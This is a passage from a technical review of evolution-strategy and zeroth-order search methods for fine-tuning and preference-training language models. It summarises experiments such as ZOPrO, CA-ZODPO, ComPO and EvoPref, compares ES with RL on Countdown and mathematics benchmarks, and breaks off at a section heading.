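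### Progress when every perturbed model is worse

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) examined how a population of 30 can train a model with 7 billion parameters. They come from the same laboratory as several of the researchers who did the original work with populations of 30. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number, and compared each perturbed model with the current one.

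At the start of training, a substantial share of the perturbed models did better than the current model. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, yet the current model kept improving. The search was therefore not working by finding better models and moving towards them.

Part of the explanation is that random directions in very many dimensions all have almost exactly the same length. Each perturbed model is therefore about the same distance from the current one, and curvature lowers its score by a similar amount. Computing z-scores subtracts this shared loss, and the remaining differences still indicate which directions are better. When the researchers tried the same directions at smaller distances, the scores mostly correlated with those at the larger distance.

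Dailey and colleagues approximate the average gain in reward from one update by

α · (benefit of moving uphill) − (α² / 2N) · (sum of the curvatures),

where α is the step size and N the population size. The first term does not depend on N. A larger population only reduces the sideways movement and the penalty for it. In the Sudoku runs, the gain per update stopped growing at a population of about 30. At that point, the model still moved about 15,000 times as far sideways as it did uphill:

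√(7,000,000,000 / 30) ≈ 15,000.

The sum of the curvatures is also the numerator of the effective rank, so this result rests on the same idea as Malladi and colleagues' theorem. In both, a sideways movement of any size is tolerable if the landscape is flat enough.

However, a population of 30 is enough only for the step size used. In the formula, a larger N allows a larger α, and if α grows in proportion to N, so does the gain per update, until the steps become too long for the approximation to hold. Cho and Han prove a related result for continuous rewards. If the total number of perturbed pairs is fixed and the step size is proportional to the population, many updates with a small population produce the same average movement and accumulated noise as a few updates with a large one.

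The total number of evaluations is a better measure of the work a search requires than the population size. The runs by Dailey and colleagues had 500 updates, 30 perturbed models per update and 800 problems per model. That comes to 12 million responses to grade, which is feasible for a program but not for people.

Noisy verdicts would increase the number of evaluations needed. The benefit term shrinks as the random error in the scores grows, and once that error dominates, doubling it halves the benefit. Wider perturbations help, and Dailey and colleagues saw this even when a program did the grading. Perturbations of width 0.0001 or 0.00025 produced more models that beat the current one than a width of 0.001 did, but training made much less progress because small irregularities in the score obscured the differences.

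### How often a random change improves a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how many good models lie close to a pretrained one. They define solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises the score on a task by at least a given margin. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this density rose steadily with model size, which suggests that extra parameters do not only make the search harder.

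RandOpt trains models by guessing alone, with no successive updates. It creates several thousand perturbed models, keeps the 50 that do best on some training problems, and has those 50 vote on each new answer. With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The comparison favours RandOpt in one respect, since PPO and GRPO gave a single answer while RandOpt had 50 votes. The other methods also improved when they could vote. Keeping only the best perturbed model worked much less well than keeping 50.

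Pretraining appears essential. RandOpt scored near zero on models with random weights and failed on the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2. It brought only small gains at 0.5 billion parameters, then improved rapidly from about 1.5 billion. Gan and Isola found the same contrast in a small network that predicts curves. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, randomly perturbing its weights produced a variety of plausible continuations, some of which fitted a test line well. Perturbing the weights of an untrained network barely changed its output.

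Part of the improvement is superficial. For a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's accuracy came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. The perturbed models that did best on one task also tended to do worse on others, so a search that scores only one task could easily damage performance on the others.

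In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) dispute the importance of perturbing the weights. They left the model unchanged and added a random bias to its logits, the scores it uses to choose the next token. This matched or beat perturbing every weight on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting. They argue that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the logits.

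If they are right, Gan and Isola's results are weaker evidence that expert models surround the pretrained one. The results would still fit the idea that the search has few effective dimensions, because a logit bias has only one number per vocabulary token. But neither paper's guessing experiments reproduce what ES does over hundreds of updates, and Dailey and colleagues' runs kept improving after perturbations had stopped producing better models.

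### When perturbed pairs tie

A search learns nothing from a pair of perturbed models with equal scores. Ties almost never happen with a continuous loss, but they are common when each answer is simply right or wrong and a batch contains few questions. Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

q ≈ 1 / √(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

where B is the number of questions in the batch, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' successes and failures. Two models that get the same questions right have a high ρ and tie more often.

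They checked the formula on GSM8K with three sizes of Qwen2.5 and four batch sizes, without any training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 questions, p was 0.466 and ρ was 0.424, so the predicted probability of a tie was 0.186, and the observed share of ties was 0.190. Across all 12 combinations, the average error was 0.020.

The chance that every pair in a population of N pairs ties is q^N, or about 3.6% for two pairs in this example. In all 12 combinations, five pairs or fewer were enough for a 95% chance that at least one would not tie. The search needs more pairs when a model nearly always fails. With an accuracy of 1%, 16 questions and a correlation of 0.4, about five pairs in six would tie, and the search would need 17 pairs for the same 95% chance.

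Ties therefore cannot explain why training with right-or-wrong rewards seemed to need a population of about 30 when MeZO worked with a single pair. Cho and Han trace much of the difference to the z-scores. Suppose the models in one pair differ by one correct answer and those in a second pair tie. Normalising turns these differences into +1 and −1. The second pair's direction now gets a full-sized step, although the tie gives no information about it, and the first pair's direction gets the same weight as if its models had differed by ten answers.

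Cho and Han trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and TREC, using two pairs per update. With normalisation, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases. Without it, none collapsed and all improved except the smallest model on GSM8K, which was probably too weak at mathematics. These results suggest that some apparent limits on population size come from the algorithm's details, though Cho and Han do not claim that two pairs are always enough.

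The same problem could arise with preferences if models were scored by counting their wins from a small panel. A reward model gives each response a fine-grained score, so two perturbed models would rarely tie unless they wrote the same responses. This is another practical reason to keep a reward model, besides reducing the number of human labels needed.

### Training from scratch

So far, the evidence that search can avoid needing more evaluations as models grow comes from models already trained with gradients. Without that training, it is much harder to keep the number of evaluations from growing with the number of parameters.

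Chaubard and colleagues trained small recurrent language models almost entirely by search. When all the parameters share one loss, perturbing one part of the model adds noise to the estimate for every other part. To reduce this noise, they split the model into separate experts, each with its own data and loss. With k equal experts, the relative variance falls by a factor of about k. In a test with four experts, they measured a 4.02-fold reduction.

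The results below show the loss on held-out text with about 8.44 million parameters and 150 GPU-hours. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the next byte, so lower is better.

| Method | Loss per byte |
|---|---|
| Two separate experts | 1.76 |
| One model, 64 directions per update | 2.00 |
| One model, 256 directions | 2.11 |
| One model, 1,024 directions | 2.00 |
| One model, EGGROLL | 2.21 |

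Using 16 times as many directions brought no benefit within this budget, because estimating each update more accurately left time for fewer updates. Splitting the model helped partly because the smaller experts ran faster. With equal numbers of updates, the loss was 1.87 with splitting and 2.00 without. A drawback of splitting is that the experts cannot learn from one another's data. These models were also about a thousand times smaller than those that ES has fine-tuned, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the approach would work at a useful size.

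*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it processes text, instead of to weights. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 outputs for each token. If the search finds which changes to the outputs would help, the method can use the layer's inputs to work out how to change the weights, much as in Vemula and colleagues' regression example.

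Dust also perturbs each token independently, so one pass through a text tests thousands of perturbations. A method that perturbs weights needs a different model for each perturbation. Dahal and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL for texts of a million tokens or more. A model with 243 million parameters did better than one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, so more parameters did not make this kind of search less efficient.

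Dust came close to backpropagation only with large populations, which take substantially more computation. How the two compare also depends on the optimiser. In Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), a public contest for training without a backward pass, the Dust baseline matched backpropagation when both used plain gradient descent but fell behind when both used AdamW, a variant of Adam.

Perturbing activations may help less with human preferences than with next-word prediction. In next-word prediction, every token has its own loss, so Dust can reward thousands of perturbations separately. A person gives one verdict on a whole response, and all the perturbations within that response would have to share it. Separating their effects would take many more responses, and policy gradients have the same difficulty with long texts.

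## Experiments that trained language models on preferences by search

Researchers have used search to train language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on preferences. Most of these experiments took their judgements from another network or a file of stored comparisons, so they test the milder version of the proposal rather than the one in which people compare perturbed models directly. In some experiments search did all the preference training, while in others it only adjusted a model that had already been trained with DPO.

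### A first test on accuracy and F1

The earliest evidence, from 2023, is the test in which Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to train a small model on accuracy instead of cross-entropy, the smooth loss of next-word prediction. The test did not involve preferences. The table adds three tasks to the two already described. In one of them, a 13-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset, and the score was F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

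| Task | Before training | MeZO on accuracy or F1 | MeZO on cross-entropy | Backpropagation on cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 79.0 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 35.5 | 48.9 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50.2 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 88.7 |
| TREC (type of question) | 32.0 | 68.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| SQuAD (answering questions) | 46.2 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

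On every task, the model trained with MeZO on the raw score did better than the untrained model but 0.3 to 25.7 points worse than the model trained with MeZO on cross-entropy. The optimiser was the same, so the gap comes from the objective.

DPO's loss is a differentiable surrogate for human preferences, although Malladi and colleagues, in a paper published the same year, listed human preferences among the objectives "without clear differentiable surrogates". This evidence suggests that a search for preferred responses would also do better with a graded score than with only wins and losses.

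### Search on a learned reward model

Galatolo and colleagues describe their 2025 method, ZOPrO, as the first use of zeroth-order search to train language models on preferences. They considered Zhang and Ying's vote-based algorithms too slow to be practical, so they kept a reward model and tried to speed up the search.

They first observed ordinary training, using backpropagation to train Llama 3.2 1B with an online version of DPO and with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. In each round, the policy learned from the reward model, and then the reward model learned from comparisons of the policy's new responses. The policy tended to move in a similar direction from one round to the next and roughly at right angles to the reward model's movement.

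ZOPrO builds both observations into its noise. Let Δ be the policy's total movement in the previous round, and u a random vector of the same length, at right angles to the reward model's last movement. Each perturbation is then

z = a·Δ + √(1 − a²)·u,

where a falls from 1 to 0 during the round. The first perturbations go back and forth along the previous round's path, and the last ones are random. Halfway through, at a = 0.6 for instance, the two parts have weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The rest is the two-point estimator from earlier, applied to the RLOO objective.

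The right-angle rule probably contributes little. It rules out only one direction among millions, and a random vector in a space that large is almost perpendicular to that direction anyway. For the same reason, two unrelated training runs would also look perpendicular. If the special noise helps, the more likely reason is that Δ acts as a kind of momentum. Galatolo and colleagues compared ZOPrO with PPO and RLOO but not with a search that used plain noise, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

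The search started from a model already trained on demonstrations and replaced backpropagation through the policy. During training, a reward model scored the outputs and Llama 3.1 8B made the comparisons used to keep the reward model up to date, so no person judged outputs. The table gives the change in average reward over one round and how long that round took on four A100 processors.

| Task | PPO | RLOO | ZOPrO |
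|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | −0.40 in 5 h 30 min | +0.50 in 5 h | +0.25 in 1 h 20 min |
| Summarisation | +0.70 in 49 min | +0.15 in 42 min | +0.17 in 14 min |
| English–German translation | +0.11 in 1 h 15 min | +0.20 in 36 min | +0.15 in 6 min |

In conversation training, ZOPrO gained half as much reward as RLOO in about a quarter of the time. Its peak memory was 12 gigabytes, compared with 18 for PPO and 18.5 for RLOO. Galatolo and colleagues argue that ZOPrO could compete with RLOO if it ran for as long, but this assumes that the reward would keep rising at its early rate. PPO was an unreliable baseline because in their first trials it easily collapsed into producing only end-of-text markers. ZOPrO saved only a modest amount of time over Online DPO, which needed 1 hour 49 minutes per round of conversation training and for which they report no reward.

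Galatolo and colleagues acknowledge that ZOPrO falls short of some state-of-the-art methods, and that they measured success mainly by the reward, when comparing the outputs themselves would be a firmer test. One of their sample translations shows why the reward is not enough. The English describes a man who turned informant after somebody testified against him, but the German says he was unmasked and translates "testifying" as "testete" ("tested"). The reward model gave this translation 2.67, the higher of the two translation scores they show.

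The experiment was also small. All the methods trained adapters, not the full weights, and responses had at most 53 tokens. The search was sensitive to its settings too. The model became incoherent when the step size or noise was too large, and failed to improve when either was too small.

### Search on the DPO loss

In a follow-up, *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, Huang and Galatolo (2026) dropped the reward model and used search to minimise DPO's loss on stored comparisons. That loss is smooth in the policy's parameters, so saving memory was the only reason to avoid backpropagation.

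One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. The model first learned to imitate the chosen responses. Preference training with plain MeZO then made it worse. On 500 test prompts, a 32-billion-parameter judge model preferred the response of the model from before preference training 37.4% of the time and that of the MeZO-trained model 25.8% of the time. At some steps, MeZO's DPO training loss was slightly lower than that of the method that worked, so a falling loss did not guarantee better responses.

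CA-ZODPO, the method that worked, perturbs the weights in directions where the gradient is likely to lie. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is a product of the layer's inputs and the signals that backpropagation would send from the layers above. Each row of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the input vectors, so noise at right angles to all of them is wasted. CA-ZODPO runs both responses through the model, records each layer's inputs, and subtracts one set from the other. It then perturbs the weights only along a few directions that account for most of the difference. Huang and Galatolo tried between one and eight directions per layer. One was the least stable, and four or eight worked better.

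| Comparison (32-billion-parameter judge) | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO against the starting model | 25.8% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| CA-ZODPO against the starting model | 34.6% | 36.8% | 28.6% |
| Backpropagated DPO against the starting model | 26.6% | 55.0% | 18.4% |
| MeZO against backpropagated DPO | 23.4% | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| CA-ZODPO against backpropagated DPO | 34.2% | 32.8% | 33.0% |

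CA-ZODPO clearly beats MeZO, winning 40.8% of direct comparisons and losing 27.2%, but its gain over the starting model is less certain. It won 173 comparisons against the starting model and lost 143, and a fair coin would produce a gap at least that wide about 9% of the time. With a smaller judge, the gap was wider, at 34.2% wins to 26.4% losses. CA-ZODPO's near-tie with backpropagated DPO has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

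That DPO run also looks weak. More than half of its comparisons with the starting model were ties, which suggests it changed the model little. Huang and Galatolo list the learning rates and noise widths they tried for both search methods but give no such list for DPO, so a better-tuned DPO run might have been harder to match.

Subtracting the two responses' inputs may not be essential either. A version that used both responses' inputs without subtracting them lost to the full method 31.8% to 35.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

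The evidence for the memory saving is stronger. With texts of 2,048 tokens and a batch of four, CA-ZODPO needed 11.1 gigabytes and backpropagation needed 26.9, though the backpropagation run stored its intermediate results instead of recomputing them to save memory. Each CA-ZODPO update takes three forward passes, and Huang and Galatolo caution that lower memory use does not mean faster training.

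### Search on the pairs that DPO handles badly

In *ComPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did most of the preference training with gradients and used search to repair a known fault in DPO. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. If the log-probability of the preferred response drops by 1 and that of the rejected one by 3, the gap widens by 2 and the loss falls, but the preferred response is only 37% as likely as before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be bad. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely, and DPO has made a small model comply with dangerous requests that it previously refused.

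Earlier work linked the problem to pairs in which the two responses are similar. One remedy is to discard those pairs, but they may still contain useful information. ComPO instead sets aside every pair whose responses differ in log-probability by at most 3 under the starting model. Neither response in such a pair is more than about 20 times as likely as the other, which is a small difference for whole responses. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs, and the search then uses 100 of those set aside.

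The search relies on a comparison oracle, which is anything that can tell which of two candidates is better without telling by how much. In ComPO the candidates are the current model and a perturbed one. The perturbed model counts as better only if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely. One update goes as follows:

1. The computer draws 1,600 to 1,800 random directions in the weights of the model's output layer and leaves all other weights alone.
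2. It perturbs the layer along each direction and applies the oracle's test.
3. It adds up the directions that passed, subtracts those that failed, and scales the result to length one.
4. It sets the small entries to zero, which leaves about 1% of them.
5. It moves the weights along the result, with a longer step if more directions passed, and skips the update if no more than 20% did.

Each test only computes the probabilities of two stored responses, so the models don't generate any text during this process and nobody has to read any. The preferences come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the judgements. With 1,600 directions per update, 100 updates take 160,000 tests, or a little under four hours on 30 GPUs at the speed reported for Mistral-7B.

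The test applies a non-differentiable rule to two probabilities, but both probabilities have gradients. Backpropagation could find a direction that raises one and lowers the other, and if only the output layer is trained, it would not have to go through the rest of the network. ComPO thus supports a different use of preference pairs more than it supports search.

The theory behind it is also weak. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the parameter count, provided that the gradient is concentrated in a few parameters and that some smooth objective agrees with the oracle on every comparison. The second condition fails in a simple case. Suppose that model B makes both responses more likely than model A does. Neither model passes the test against the other, so the objective must assign them equal values. Suppose also that model C makes the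 preferred response slightly more likely than A does and the rejected one slightly less likely, with both still less likely than in B. B and C must then have equal values too, but C passes the test against A and so must have a higher value. No objective can meet all three requirements, so the theorem can describe the method only approximately.

### What ComPO adds to DPO

The main results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. The rates below are corrected for length because language models used as judges tend to favour longer responses. The figures for the untrained models come from *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, the September 2026 extension of the work.

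| Model | Before preference training | DPO on all pairs | DPO on clear pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 7.3% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 16.5% | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 3.2% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 24.1% | 32.6% | 35.8% |

These numbers overstate ComPO's typical gain, since each is the best of five runs. For Mistral-7B Instruct, the extension gives an average of 25.0% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the typical gain over DPO was about 0.9 points instead of 2. Increasing the number of directions to 5,400 per update raised the average to 26.5%. ComPO also added 0.8 to 2.1 points to models trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no copy of the original model.

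Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, Mistral-7B Instruct rose from 5.86 with DPO to 7.69 with ComPO. On Arena-Hard, the same model fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Its average response length had dropped from 513 to 468, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length. The shorter responses may explain the lower score, though the extension paper cautions that this is unproven.

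The extension adds an online version. The name might suggest that somebody judges the model's fresh responses, but the preferences still come from the stored pairs. The model writes new responses only so that the computer can measure how far it has drifted from a reference model. The measure, d̂, is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities per token. When it exceeds a threshold τ, the next step shrinks:

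step size = γ / (1 + ρ · max(d̂ − τ, 0)).

If ρ times the excess is 1, for example, the step is half its normal length. This control is looser than the one in the accompanying theorem, which rejects any update that would take the model beyond a fixed KL divergence. The practical version sets no hard limit and does not check the next model before moving to it. An optional replay step tries new noise on batches of pairs that recently produced an update.

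| Model | DPO | DPO, then ComPO | With drift control | With drift control and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.28% | 16.20% | 17.43% | 18.57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.72% | 12.35% | 12.70% | 13.05% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 38.30% | 40.00% | 42.07% | 42.55% |

These are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, this time with GPT-4.1 in the evaluation. On Arena-Hard, most of Qwen's gain came from DPO, which raised it from 16.2% to 29.3% before the full search procedure took it to 32.6%. Most of Gemma's gain came from search, which added 6.8 points after DPO had added 2.1. Search always followed DPO, so none of these figures measure how a model would do if ComPO did all its preference training.

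### Evolving a population of adapters

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, gave evolutionary search the whole task. They froze Mistral-7B-Instruct and evolved 32 LoRA adapters for it over 50 generations. In each generation the adapters answered the same 256 prompts and received three scores:

- helpfulness, from a learned reward model;
- harmlessness, from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3;
- honesty, from accuracy on 100 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

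EvoPref keeps the three scores separate, whereas most search methods in this field would add them together. It selects adapters with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for problems with several goals. One adapter dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. NSGA-II gives priority to adapters that few others dominate and, among equals, to those with the fewest close neighbours, to keep the population spread out. New adapters are made by adding random noise to the selected ones and, 30% of the time, by blending one with an adapter from an archive. The archive divides the range of possible scores into a grid of 1,000 cells and keeps the best adapter found in each.

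A full run requires scoring about 410,000 responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, which is feasible only because neural networks do the scoring. No person judged outputs during the search. Afterwards, Guo and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen responses and found that those from the gradient-trained models were more formulaic. They ran no formal human evaluation, which they acknowledge as a gap, and they leave human feedback during evolution to future work.

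The baselines were four related gradient methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO), two other multi-goal evolutionary algorithms, and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adjusts the shape of its noise as it learns. Each had 48 GPU-hours, and the figures are medians of 30 runs.

| Method | RewardBench | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Safe responses | Preference coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.9% | 7.51 | 51.8% | 89.2% | 67.1% |
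| ORPO | 75.0% | 7.58 | 51.5% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| CMA-ES | 74.0% | 7.43 | 51.1% | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| EvoPref | 75.5% | 7.62 | 53.3% | 91.2% | 82.5% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize the last column most. They sorted prompts into 50 clusters and measured the share of clusters on which a method exceeded 60% accuracy. They argue that gradient methods converge on one narrow style and that using a population avoids this. However, an EvoPref run ends with about 187 adapters in its archive, while a DPO run produces one model, so part of the advantage may come from comparing a collection with a single model. The measure is also a poor guide to quality, since random search scored 68.8% on it, more than DPO, but came last on RewardBench.

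EvoPref leads ORPO by half a point in quality, measured on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two responses. Its leads in honesty and safety are larger, but EvoPref was optimized partly on the tests used to measure them. During evolution, its honesty score used 100 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, and its harmlessness score came from the same classifier that graded safety at the end. The gradient methods used only preference pairs for training.

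The CMA-ES run is the closest these experiments come to a direct comparison between an evolution strategy and DPO on a learned preference reward. CMA-ES searched for a single model that maximised a weighted sum of the three scores. It scored less than one point below DPO on each of the four measures of quality, even though it had the same training on honesty and safety as EvoPref.

The CMA-ES baseline was also presumably a simplified version of the method. Standard CMA-ES tracks how every pair of parameters varies together. For these adapters, which have nearly 7 million weights, that would require a matrix of more than 40 trillion entries, far too large for the 24 gigabytes that the runs used. It is still unknown how the plain method of Qiu and colleagues, with its population of 30, would perform on a learned preference reward, because their own experiment on response style used a rule about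 length as the reward.

### Letting people judge perturbed models

The radical version of the proposal has been tested much less on language models. Zhang and Ying's policy-gradient search used simulated votes in a small grid world, and EGGROLL-IPO was tried only in controlled experiments on voting problems. One obstacle is cost. Another is that people would have to read the perturbed models' output, which a random change to the weights might make offensive or dangerous.

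*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, requires every model that produces responses during training, including the perturbed ones, to meet a set of safety limits on average. The starting model must already meet these limits. People compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also judge whether single responses are acceptable, which lets the algorithm estimate how far the model is from each limit.

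The search then maximises helpfulness plus a small multiple of the logarithm of each safety margin. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero (it is −2.3 at a margin of 0.1 and −6.9 at 0.001), so the objective pushes the model away from the limit. The algorithm also uses cautious estimates of the margins and shortens any step that might cross a limit.

Two changes make its estimates steadier than those of Zhang and Ying. It uses each pair of responses to test a separate random direction, whereas Zhang and Ying use all the pairs to test the same one. Both models also use the same random numbers to pick tokens, so their responses are identical until the perturbation first changes a choice. This removes most of the differences due to chance in sampling.

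The theory allows for of the order of 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ human judgements, where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of parameters. The first term does not depend on d, but it is larger only if ε is below 1/d⁵. For a model with a billion parameters, that means an error below 10⁻⁴⁵, so in practice the d⁵ term would dominate and the guarantee would require too many judgements to collect.

In experiments on a synthetic problem and a language-model alignment task, ZO-LBPG stayed within its safety limits throughout training. The comparison method, which enforces the limits only in the long run, repeatedly violated them but came closer to the best achievable reward.

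## Comparisons with reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks

Most direct comparisons between search and reinforcement learning (RL) use tasks that a program can score, such as arithmetic. The reward is then exact, takes almost no compute and stays the same from training to testing, so a difference between two methods that start from the same model has to come from the methods and their settings. In preference training, by contrast, a disappointing result can come from the optimiser, the reward model or the judge who grades the final responses.

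Automatically scored tasks leave out much of what makes preference training hard. People don't disagree about whether a sum is correct, so there are no conflicting judgments to average, and there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. These tasks may be harder for search in one respect, because the scoring program usually gives only 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and search tends to do better with graded scores.

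### Countdown

The best-known comparison uses Countdown, the arithmetic game on which Dailey and colleagues also trained. For example, given the numbers 49, 41 and 73 and a target of 17, one solution is 49 − (73 − 41). Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 such problems and tested them on 2,000 others. ES ran for 500 updates, each using 30 perturbed copies of the model, for a total of three million graded answers. The RL runs stopped after the same number of graded answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. GRPO-Zero and VERL are RL software packages, and Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, does not divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

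| Model | Before training | ES | PPO | GRPO (GRPO-Zero) | GRPO (VERL) | Dr.GRPO (VERL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 37.3 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 60.5 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 66.8 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 |
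| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 51.6 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 61.2 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 |

ES scored highest on every model. It beat the best RL result by an average of seven points, with leads ranging from 0.9 to 16.7. With 2,000 test problems, the two smallest leads (0.9 and 1.9) could be due to chance.

The size of ES's lead depends heavily on the RL code it is compared with. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO scored 32.5% with one package and 37.8% with the other, and Dr.GRPO scored 43.8%. ES therefore leads the weakest of these baselines by 28 points and the strongest by 17. On the smallest Qwen model, GRPO learned almost nothing with the GRPO-Zero package but reached 13.0% with VERL, so changing the package closed nearly the whole gap with ES.

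The comparison also depends on how well the RL baselines were tuned. For PPO and GRPO-Zero, Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on each model and kept the best. They ran the VERL baselines, which gave the best RL result on six of the seven models, with the package's default settings for mathematics. ES also used one fixed setting throughout, which is an advantage because a method that works without tuning needs fewer runs. But more tuning of the RL baselines might well have narrowed the gap further.

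The two sides had equal numbers of answers but not equal computation, and here the comparison was hard on ES. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, count about two operations per parameter for each token in a forward pass and four in a backward pass. An answer in ES takes one forward pass. An answer in GRPO takes a forward pass through the policy, another through the frozen original model for the KL penalty, and a backward pass, which makes eight operations instead of two. By this count, GRPO with a KL penalty had about four times as much computation as ES on Countdown and still lost. (The count leaves out the work of generating ES's noise.)

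### Mathematics benchmarks and puzzles

The lead disappears on standard mathematics tests. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, and compared the resulting model with three publicly released RL models. The averages in the last column are unweighted.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AMC | MATH500 | Average |
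|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 43.4 | 53.0 | 26.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zero (GRPO) | 26.7 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 78.0 | 45.1 |
| OpenReasoner-Zero (PPO) | 6.7 | 30.1 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 80.6 | 40.8 |
| Oat-Zero (Dr.GRPO) | 33.3 | 30.5 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 49.6 |
| ES, checkpoint 1 | 20.0 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 46.6 |
| ES, checkpoint 2 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 39.7 | 59.0 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
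| ES, checkpoint 3 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 45.6 |

All three ES checkpoints average higher than two of the RL models and lower than Oat-Zero. Qiu and colleagues call ES "competitive", which seems right. AIME has only 30 questions, so the difference between 20.0 and 33.3 is four questions.

This comparison is less controlled than the one on Countdown. SimpleRL-Zero and Oat-Zero learned from MATH, but OpenReasoner-Zero learned from a dataset its developers had built, so its scores reflect different data as well as a different algorithm. Nobody matched the number of answers or the amount of computation across methods. Qiu and colleagues also had no separate validation set and picked their ES checkpoints using scores on these same benchmarks. They describe this as standard practice, so the RL models may have had the same advantage. However, the RL developers had refined their methods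 specifically for mathematics, while Qiu and colleagues used the plain ES algorithm with little tuning.

ES also improved models' performance on two puzzles that they could hardly solve before training. On ARC-AGI, which requires inferring the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.2% to 29.5% on 200 evaluation tasks. On four-by-four Sudoku, a 3-billion-parameter model went from about 2% to either 66.5% or 69.5% (Qiu and colleagues report both figures). They ran no RL on either puzzle. For ARC-AGI they cite an earlier report in which GRPO achieved little, but that is not a controlled comparison. The results are therefore evidence that ES works on these puzzles, but not that it works better than RL.

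Each of the 2,500 updates in the Sudoku run tested 32 perturbed models on 800 puzzles, for a total of 64 million graded answers. A program can grade that many, but it is over a thousand times the 60,000 human comparisons in the largest of Ziegler and colleagues' main preference runs.

### EGGROLL against GRPO

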